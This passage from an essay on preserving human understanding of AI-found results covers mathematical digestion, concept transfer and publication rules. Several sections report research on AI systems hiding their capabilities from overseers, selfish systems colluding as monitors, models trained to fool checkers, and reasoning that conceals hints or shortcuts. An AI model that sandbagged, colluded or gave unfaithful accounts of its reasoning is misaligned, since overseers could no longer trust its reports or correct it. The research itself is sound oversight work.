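Mohseni's model suggests why waiting could fail. While AI still needs people, they can halt its development. Once it no longer needs them, it has no reason to keep earlier promises unless something forces it to. People who foresee this may halt development early, even when both sides would gain from continuing. People also need to know how capable the AI is, but if they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, a capable system has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. Mohseni therefore recommends making binding arrangements while people still have leverage, and tracking both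 AI's capabilities and its dependence on people.

### If AI is reliably aligned

The argument depends heavily on whom AI is aligned with. If each system does exactly what its user wants, a company's systems will serve the company, and the competition that worries Kulveit and colleagues will continue. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that aligned parts don't necessarily make an aligned society. He cites a study of software that tells police where to patrol. Even if officers record crime accurately, they record more of it where they patrol more, so the software sends them back to the same places. Each step seems reasonable, but the patrols drift away from where crime occurs.

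If AI systems instead care about people in general and tell them the truth, most of the argument fails. Such systems would leave people a good share of resources whether or not the systems needed people. They would warn people about lost influence, take objections seriously, and insist on keeping enough trained engineers. The critic thinks that refusing to hand over control to such systems could be a grave mistake, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. Heidari and Mohseni's appeal to self-government would remain, but better evidence about AI wouldn't settle that disagreement because it is about values.

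Alignment would also have to last. In Mohseni's model, aligned systems, which leave some resources to people, grow more slowly than selfish systems, which keep everything. Suppose aligned systems leave a tenth of their resources to people. If monitors catch one selfish system in five and take half of what it has, a selfish system's expected loss is also a tenth, so it gains nothing by being selfish. If they catch only one in ten, the expected loss is a twentieth, and selfish systems spread. Mohseni wants the monitors to come from outside the AI systems they watch, because selfish systems could otherwise end up monitoring one another. People are the obvious candidates, but they would have to understand enough to recognize a selfish system.

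## Turning machine results into human understanding

People can recover some understanding by reworking a machine's result until they can explain it. Mathematicians call this digestion, and they did it publicly several times in 2026. Researchers also start from the model itself, trying to teach people what it has learned or to make it write more clearly.

### The Jacobian conjecture

On July 19, 2026, Alpöge announced that he had used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps, made from polynomials, that send each point of a space to a point in that space. According to the conjecture, if such a map always sends nearby points to different places, then it sends all points to different places. A ramp in a parking garage illustrates the behavior that the conjecture rules out. Seen from above, two cars close together on the ramp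 are always in different spots, but cars on different floors can be in the same spot.

Alpöge's map is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. It sends three points, including (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had checked the map by machine by July 20. But about 1,300 unwanted terms had to cancel, and the formulas didn't show why they did.

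Two days after the announcement, Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. Others had already found geometric explanations, and Tao wanted one that used less advanced geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

His version is about multiplying polynomials. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor stands alone. A map that sends each such pair to its product therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic. Now change the cubic slightly, so that its roots are 1.01, 2 and 3.02. Anyone who started from the pair with x − 1 alone can tell that the new pair has x − 1.01 alone. Pairs that are close together therefore have different products, like cars close together on the ramp. (Tao also has to fix the size of the factors, since doubling one and halving the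 other doesn't change the product.)

For a counterexample, the pairs must also form an ordinary three-dimensional space, which in general they don't. Tao shows by calculation that they do if he allows only certain cubics, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this step. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (August 2026) explains the counterexample without relying on a choice of coordinates.

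On September 12, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Van den Essen, 2026) showed how someone could have found a counterexample without AI, using only very elementary mathematics. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps that send as many points as one likes to the same place. So within four months people could state the key idea, rebuild the example and produce new ones. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

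*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rebuilding a formal proof from independently reconstructing its argument. A computer can rebuild the proof without anyone learning anything. Van den Essen's note is a good example of independently reconstructing the argument.

Weinreich doubts that digestion can replace writing proofs, because he thinks mathematicians understand an argument best when they write it up themselves. Tao disclosed only that he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, which is less help from AI than Weinreich reports. Tao and van den Essen did their own writing, each with tools he already knew well. Weinreich's point is therefore a good reason to digest a proof by rewriting it instead of just reading it. It applies better to the large number of follow-up papers that he says appeared within a week, many written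 with a lot of help from AI.

Digestion doesn't always go this well. Tao titled his August post on another counterexample *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*. It concerns a conjecture about shifting functions in time and frequency.

### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He got many such pairs from a square grid. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into one unit. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the best grids. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in the spring of 2026.

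*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof and the reflections of nine mathematicians. Bloom had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on April 16, about a month before he learned that AI had solved it. The paper was out by May 20, so the group had a few weeks at most to write it.

The model had replaced Erdős's grid with grids from richer number systems. Mathematicians had thought of doing this, but Sawin, one of the nine, explains that they were probably put off because choosing any one number system and letting the grid grow gave Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggested that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the size limit fixed and moved to more and more complicated systems. Tsimerman, who had briefly tried to find a counterexample himself, had thought of this too but found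 it "a very scary dynamic."

The nine mathematicians simplified the proof. The model used many prime numbers and had to control them all at once, but Sawin saw that a single prime, such as 101, is enough. They also traced the main ideas to earlier papers that the model's version had not properly cited. Their proof is a few pages long and written for readers who have taken a graduate course in number theory. By comparison, *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a formal version that is 14,831 lines long in Lean.

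Sawin then tried to apply the method to two related problems, one about the minimum number of different distances between n points and one about unit distances in three dimensions. He identified serious obstacles in both, which no one could have done from the statement of the theorem alone.

Bloom thinks the proof taught mathematicians something new, but not as much as they might have hoped. It showed that number theory is more relevant to such problems than they had suspected, but it did not give them any powerful new geometric tools.

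In the same paper, Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short. Writing such a list is also a good goal for digestion, because someone who can do it knows which steps contain the ideas and which are routine. Some proofs may not have a short list.

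### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places in a network takes about n³ steps with the textbook method. Computer scientists had built a large theory on the hypotheses that no method does substantially better on either problem.

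An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some constructions in cryptography. With no human input during the session, the model instead found an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses. Anthropic shared the algorithm with two experts in September 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published their version, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, on October 5, so they had at most about five weeks to produce it.

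Both problems come down to computing selected entries in a huge table of numbers, the product of two long, thin matrices. Computing each selected entry separately is slow, and computing the whole table wastes effort. The new algorithm starts from a known recursive method for the whole table and skips any branch that leads only to unwanted entries. Skipping branches would not save much in most such methods, and the two authors had tried similar approaches without success. This one works because it uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which lets many entries share the same intermediate products.

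Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced Claude's route from the table to 3SUM and shortest paths with routes that specialists already knew. They left out some slightly faster algorithms because they were much more complicated. They also strengthened the result with a method that can answer questions about entries one at a time, even when the questions aren't known in advance.

On October 14, Karingula and Lovett (2026) simplified the argument further in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, but their version gives a smaller speedup. They used a swarm of AI agents to look for simplifications. In the basic step of their version, each entry is the sum of six shared products minus one private product. Each shared product can be used in 100 or more entries, so 100 entries need only about six shared products in total.

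So far the algorithm has little practical use. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², and the method needs an enormous amount of extra computation that this formula leaves out. Theorists have mostly gained understanding. For years they linked problems by showing that a fast method for one would give a fast method for another, and took these links as evidence that all the problems were hard. Now that one of the problems has turned out to be easier than they thought, the same links give faster algorithms for dozens of others. Theorists also know some of the method's limits, such as that it doesn't help with finding four numbers that add up to zero.

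In all three cases, people understood the result within days or weeks, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The problems were famous, the arguments were short, and leading experts were willing to drop other work. Victor Wang, another of the nine, points out that participants might have been less willing to check the unit-distance proof if it had been a bit longer. Alpöge and Buckmaster had checked their fluid-flow results in Lean by August 22, but more than two weeks later they were still working around the clock to make the proofs readable. Most machine results will not get that much attention unless someone pays for it or rewards it.

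### Teaching chess and Go players what a program knows

Some programs produce no proof that people could understand. AlphaZero, for example, just plays good chess moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't know, and to teach them to grandmasters.

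They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it had chosen from those it had considered and rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero made better choices after training on examples of it.

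Four top grandmasters then solved some puzzles on their own, saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each grandmaster saw only a few dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain was about one extra correct answer. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

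The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition of any concept. They could apply the ideas to new cases, but someone who finds the right move this way may not be able to tell a student why it is right.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that some of a model's concepts may have no human equivalent. Part of their argument is mathematical, that if a model's internal states can vary continuously, they have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions in any language. This is true, but it is also true of the possible temperatures of a cup of tea, which people can understand. The important question is whether trained models use concepts that people can't learn, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can answer it. Schut and colleagues' work can't answer it either, because they discarded any concept that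 they couldn't teach to another network.

Go players have been learning from machines for longer and in much larger numbers. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to judge the quality of each move. Quality had changed little for decades, but it rose after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Players also made more moves that no one had tried before in the same position. Some of the gain may come from memorizing openings that programs recommend, which wouldn't require much understanding.

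People have also learned about a program's weaknesses from another program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won by surrounding a large ring of KataGo's stones, a threat that KataGo didn't detect until too late. People could explain this weakness in a sentence, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Overseers would want to know about such a weakness, which KataGo's excellent record had not revealed.

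### Training models to write for readers

People would have less to work out if AI systems wrote more clearly, but human readers are too slow to reward clear writing during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model as the reader instead.

In the experiment, a strong model wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and a weaker model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers rewarded the strong model in one role for correct solutions that the weaker model accepted, and in another for wrong solutions that fooled it. They repeated the process over several rounds.

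As training went on, people with little time to check the solutions got better at judging the ones from the helpful role. So writing that was easy for a weak model to check was also easy for people to check. But people got worse at judging solutions from the deceptive role, so the training also made the strong model better at fooling them. The strong model in its helpful role also gained less accuracy than it would have from training on right answers alone.

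Kenton and colleagues' later debate training also relies on a weaker judge. Ordinary training on right answers can make a model's written reasoning harder to read. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) examined 14 models and found that most wrote partly unreadable reasoning before giving a readable answer. The unreadable parts seemed to matter, since accuracy fell by 53% when a model could use only the readable parts.

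Evaluators have also begun to score clarity separately from correctness. Jiang and colleagues mention First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics that assesses correctness, exposition and attribution individually. Such scores at least let developers tell whether a model that proves more theorems also explains them better.

### Taking scientific ideas from inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for a hypothesis to test. Felix Wong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and trained neural networks on the results. The networks then rated about 12 million other compounds.

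Before testing compounds in the laboratory, the researchers searched each promising molecule for a smaller part that would still get a high rating. If the networks had learned something real about chemistry, other molecules with the same part should often work too. They tested 283 compounds, and the ones that worked were more likely to belong to the groups that shared such a part. In mice, a compound from one of these groups reduced infections with MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics.

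Chemists learned more from the shared part than they would have from a list of good compounds, because it shows them what to keep when they modify the molecule. They still need other experiments to find out how the drug harms bacteria. The laboratory tests protected the researchers from misreading the networks, because molecules containing the shared part would have been no more likely to work than others if that part had been irrelevant.

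### Explanations that don't match the process

An explanation can be clear, persuasive and even correct without describing how a system reached its result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, while another used 6 + 9 = 15 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

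A child can learn addition from this explanation because it correctly shows why the answer is 95. The same is true of a digested theorem. People can learn from the unit-distance proof without knowing how a model found it, as long as someone can check the explanation. The check matters because a false explanation can sound just as good. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

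People who oversee a system also need to know the real reasons for its decisions. Suppose the controller of a city's grid keeps a power station off during a storm and says that the station needs maintenance, and the operators confirm that it does. If the real reason is that the station is expensive to run, the controller will keep it off in the next storm, even after the maintenance is finished. The explanation would be true but would still mislead the operators about what the controller will do. They could test the explanation by telling the controller that the maintenance is done and seeing whether its decision changes.

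Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a similar way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and looked for cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the test works on any model that shows its reasoning.

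Training can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, Google described a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which it accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its behavior had improved.

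Researchers are also looking for explanations that don't rely on the model's own account. Pierucci and colleagues describe a method that translates a network's internal activity into ordinary language, then tries to reconstruct the activity from the words alone. If the reconstruction is close, the words must contain most of the information in the activity. A close reconstruction is better evidence than a plausible story, though the words could still carry information in a form that a human reader would miss.

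Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Training for readability carries a similar risk. Developers can reward a clear final proof more safely, because mathematicians can check the proof itself. But if they also reward the model's working notes for looking clear, the notes may no longer show how the model reached its answer.

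## Rules and institutions that protect understanding

Few machine results will attract volunteers to explain them, as the Jacobian counterexample did. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that would keep people explaining results, or at least show which results no one can explain. Some institutions already have such rules. They work only if someone can enforce them and the people who follow them don't lose out to those who don't.

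### What researchers may hand over to AI

Heidari and Mohseni propose a test with two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** Researchers may delegate a task to AI only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human aims.

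How much researchers can delegate to AI depends on the task. A medical researcher summarizing hundreds of studies can let AI find and sort them, because most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together. An anthropologist living in a village can't send an AI to do her interviews, because she learns through her relationship with the villagers. Researchers can delegate the most when they are checking work they already understand. Beginners should find and fix their own errors until they can do it competently.

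No one can see whether a researcher formed her own interpretation before asking an AI for one. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask that a named person answer for each research question and conclusion. They rely on existing examinations and reviews to show whether that person can defend the work without AI. Because reviewers are scarce, Heidari and Mohseni expect journals will also have to limit how many papers each author submits.

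Their own paper is a good test case. Heidari wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without AI, but took the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can both defend the test without Claude, which readers can check by questioning them.

The test puts careful researchers at a disadvantage. Someone who spends three months explaining each result can publish four a year, while a rival who skips the explaining might publish forty. Heidari and Mohseni propose that hiring committees judge a few works that each candidate chooses. If a committee reads three papers per candidate, the rival's other 37 do little to improve their chances. This doesn't help against companies, which can publish as much as they like because they don't answer to hiring committees.

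### Four rules for results no one understands yet

Heidari and Mohseni also propose rules for verified results that people use before anyone understands them:

1. **Labeling.** A paper that reports an AI-found result says whether any person can explain why it holds.
2. **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a result no one understands says so.
3. **Building understanding.** Funders pay people to explain such results, and institutions give them credit for it.
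4. **Priority.** People first explain the results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other results depend on, and those that affect decisions about what to pursue.

Suppose an AI system finds a drug for high blood pressure. In a two-year trial with 3,000 patients it works and seems safe, but no one knows how it works. The rules would apply to this drug and to Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as follows:

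| Rule | The drug | The proof |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | "Works in a two-year trial, mechanism unknown" | "Checked in Lean, only partly explained" |
| Dependence | A guideline that combines it with another drug says that no one knows how it works | A paper that uses the theorem says that no one fully understands the proof |
| Building understanding | A funder pays pharmacologists to look for the mechanism | A funder pays number theorists to write and teach a readable proof |
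| Priority | High, because a late side effect could harm many patients | High, because many other results depend on it |

Doctors could prescribe the drug in the meantime. If a funder could afford only one of the two projects, it should probably choose the one on the drug, because the drug's trial is much more likely to have missed a problem than Lean's check is.

A yes-or-no label is too crude for the Riemann proof, since people can explain why its main inequality would be enough to prove the result but not why the inequality is true. A better label would name the people who can explain each part. Someone would also have to keep it current, because a label on the first version of the unit-distance proof would have been wrong within weeks.

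Declarations that a paper depends on unexplained results could soon be very common. Suppose that 10% of results have no human explanation, and that each paper relies on five earlier results, each of which relies on five more. If the unexplained results are spread at random, about 96% of papers depend on at least one of them. Readers would learn little from such a common declaration, so authors would need to say which unexplained result they use and what would fail without it. For formal proofs, software could do much of this, because Lean can already trace every theorem that a proof uses.

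Journals could adopt the first two rules at little cost. They could also enforce them fairly well, since an author who falsely claims to understand a result risks exposure whenever someone asks about it. Paying for explanations costs much more, and a funder that does it will have fewer new discoveries to announce.

### Tao's talk rule

Tao suggests a stricter rule, that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that credits earlier work properly. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Heidari and Mohseni would instead let such a proof into the scientific record with a label.

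Alpöge would probably fail Tao's test on the parts of the Riemann proof where, by his own account, he was paraphrasing Claude. But if he had kept the code private until he could pass, Sernau and his colleagues could not have posted a much shorter version five days later, and nobody else could have started explaining the proof. Tao doesn't say whether posting a proof online counts as publishing. Tao's rule makes more sense for journals. Anyone could post a checked and labeled proof online, but authors could publish it in a journal, and get the credit for doing so, only once they could explain the result.

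Talks take up experts' time. One-hour talks on all of OpenAI's 722 papers would fill eighteen 40-hour weeks, and with ten experts in each audience, they would take about three and a half years of combined working time. The audience also has to ask questions, because an author can rehearse a talk that an AI system wrote. Mathematicians could already try the rule in *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks that Tao lists among the new ventures, but a recording alone wouldn't let viewers question the author.

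Journal editors could enforce the rule among academics, who need publications. But a company can announce a theorem on its own website without a journal's permission, and it will usually be the first to announce one.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists and scholars from other fields met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), released on June 2. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), written by one of the sixteen, reports that more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed the declaration by June 11. The number later passed 2,600. Tao, Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, and the International Mathematical Union also endorsed it. Harris describes the Union as the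 only organization that represents mathematicians from all countries.

The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, credit earlier work, and remain responsible for the correctness of what they publish. It asks mathematical societies to hold automated results to standards that address their particular risks, and suggests requiring a human-written description of the central argument. This is weaker than Tao's rule, because an author might be able to write a description but not answer questions about it. The declaration also asks societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, which press releases and blog posts can't replace, and to support public laboratories independent of industry.

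The paper acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions. It calls for collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet the same standards as other mathematical work, and for companies to let employees and contributors speak openly about corporate policies. It also calls for governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing.

All of this is voluntary. Authors now often disclose their use of AI, perhaps partly because of the declaration, but they lose little by doing so. Companies have more to lose by waiting for peer review. OpenAI released its 722 papers four months after the declaration came out. Heidari and Mohseni say that companies help people understand results by releasing machine-checkable proofs and hinder them by releasing results faster than the community can examine them, and OpenAI did both.

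Mathematicians have some leverage. The declaration encourages them to consider its values when they choose which AI tools to use, and asks funders to do the same when they assess joint projects with companies. If enough well-known mathematicians refused to work with a company that ignored these values, the company would find it harder to get experts to vouch for its results. But each of them would give up well-paid work or powerful tools that a colleague might accept.

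### Registries and libraries of formal proofs

Some existing institutions manage formal proofs. Kim Morrison launched a public registry called Palomar in August 2026, according to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Jiang and colleagues describe how it works. Each entry refers to a fixed version of a proof, so no one can quietly change it later, and pairs the proof with a readable formal statement and a description in ordinary language. A tool called Comparator checks that the proof proves the formal statement, and an AI model checks that the statement matches the description.

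Palomar's rules are easy to enforce because software can reject a proof that fails. Authors also have a reason to use Palomar, since registration makes their claims easier to trust. But no one has to understand a proof to register it, and experts still have to judge whether the result is new and important and whether the argument is good. Palomar would be a natural place for Heidari and Mohseni's label, though someone would have to check that the label was true.

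The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* requires contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library, to disclose any use of AI, vouch for all the code they submit, and understand everything an AI wrote. Human maintainers take these requirements seriously and can enforce them by refusing code, since they give the final approval. As of March 2026, the guide said that AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards.

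This care takes time. Mathlib had just under 2,000 submissions open in September 2025, and Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, describe human review as the bottleneck on its growth. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, worries that Mathlib is still growing at only a steady rate. Ilin's alternative, Lean Pool, is an archive that AI agents maintain. It holds 211 projects with 3.2 million lines of Lean, more than the 1.9 million that Mathlib had accumulated by 2025. When a recent update moved Lean Pool to a new version of Lean, 97 of its 191 projects at the time stopped compiling, and agents had to repair them.

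AI review isn't always cheap either. Lean Pool's earlier AI reviews had a median cost of about 20 cents, but six reviews by a newer service had a median price of $89, and the project later paused that service. Ilin labels AI's role with unusual frankness, stating that people wrote only one page of the paper and AI produced almost all the rest.

In a third project, Tau Ceti, people write plans for what the library should contain and standards for reviewing it, and AI systems write and review the code. Its organizers say they are not trying to digest mathematics, which they leave to people working on libraries such as Mathlib. To protect beginners, the organizers will delete material to make room for a student if the project's plans or code make use of work the student has announced. However, a student can't reserve a whole field, such as differential geometry.

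Mathlib has so far survived competition from faster projects partly because those projects depend on it. Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib and follows its design decisions, and the Riemann proof relied on Mathlib's reviewed definitions. Human review may therefore last longest for definitions, since many people rely on them and they take far less time to read than proofs. Mathlib's rule about understanding proofs is less protected, because users can get unexplained proofs elsewhere.

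### Rewriting the longest proof

Long before AI could prove theorems, mathematicians began one of the most ambitious efforts to preserve understanding of a proof, the classification of finite simple groups. The papers that make up the proof are hard to learn from because they often use different definitions and, as *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains, leave out which earlier results they depend on. Specialists who had worked on the proof for years could navigate them, but a student starting in 2030 might not be able to, and few of those specialists would be left to ask.

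Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore set out to rewrite the proof in a single series of books, known as the second-generation proof. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume appeared. Lyons is now 81 and Solomon 77. Inna Capdeboscq has joined them, and the series has reached ten volumes but is not finished.

The machine-checked version took much less time. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how people directed dozens of AI agents that produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. At 200 lines a day, 250 days a year, a reader would need more than 860 years to read them. At 20 pages a day, the same reader would need three years for the original proof, which has about 15,000 pages, and one year for the new written proof, which was expected to fill about 5,000.

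Axiom's proof removes one reason for the rewriting, which was to find out whether the original had more gaps. The remaining reason is to let new people learn the proof, and a formal version could help with that. Nie and colleagues, who have separately formalized large parts of the classification, point out that a formal version makes every assumption and dependency explicit. An author rewriting a chapter could look up which earlier results it needs.

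No one requires this kind of work. It has survived because a few people were willing to spend decades on it for little credit. Heidari and Mohseni's third rule would help most here, because it would pay younger mathematicians to join while the older ones can still answer their questions.

### How pilots and programmers keep their skills

Aviation has faced a similar problem for decades. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, the pilots stalled the plane while flying it by hand, and all 228 people on board died. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, and to regularly practice certain maneuvers by hand in a simulator, including flying without reliable airspeed readings. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to give pilots more chances to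 fly by hand on normal flights.

These rules require airlines to pay for simulators and pilots' time, but an airline can't gain an advantage by skipping the training, because the regulator can ground its pilots. Hospitals and power grids could have similar rules. Doctors who use AI in colonoscopies could take regular tests on recorded examinations with the AI switched off, which would reveal a loss of skill without putting patients at risk. A city's grid operators could practice running the grid through a simulated storm.

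Such rules work best when people know which skills they will need. Regulators can list the maneuvers a pilot has to master, but mathematicians don't know which techniques will matter in 30 years, so they would have to maintain a much wider range of skills. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that doctoral students analyze data live and criticize unfamiliar work in their examinations, which is probably as close as a research field can get to a simulator test.

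Programmers have also begun to protect how newcomers learn. *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, a discussion about the scientific software library SciPy, quotes the rule used by mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors. Mypy's maintainers let experienced contributors use AI but close mostly AI-generated submissions from new contributors, because they want people who will stay and come to understand the code. LLVM, a project that builds compiler tools, requires contributors to label work with substantial AI-generated content. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) reports that five teams in the Rust project have adopted an AI policy for their main code repository, though it doesn't apply to every part of the project.

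Maintainers can enforce these rules because they decide what goes into their project. However, anyone can copy open-source code and develop it separately with as much AI as they like. If the copy improves faster, users may switch to it, and the original project's contributors will understand code that fewer people use.

### When speed comes first

Following all these rules could lead to deaths in an emergency. Suppose a new virus kills 1,000 people a day, and an AI system could develop a vaccine 30 days sooner if researchers let it run the whole project and interpret the results by itself. Requiring researchers to understand each step would then result in 30,000 more deaths.

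Heidari and Mohseni would allow an exception here, under four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional. The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, must decide democratically whether to make the exception. Researchers must disclose the exception, and explaining the results must become a priority afterward. People would still decide the aims, such as who gets the vaccine first and how much risk of side effects to accept. The blood-pressure drug needs no such exception.

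The second condition is the hardest to meet. If a legislature debated the exception for three weeks, the debate would use up most of the 30 days the exception was supposed to save. Lawmakers could instead decide in advance what counts as an emergency and who may declare one, as many countries already do for emergency use of medicines.

Companies and governments will also be tempted to call ordinary competition an emergency, since each can say that a rival will get there first. A law could make every exception expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the legislature renews it. Before the work begins, it could also require whoever asks for the exception to set aside money for explaining the results. A company that used an exception merely to get ahead of its rivals would then still have to pay for the work of understanding its results.
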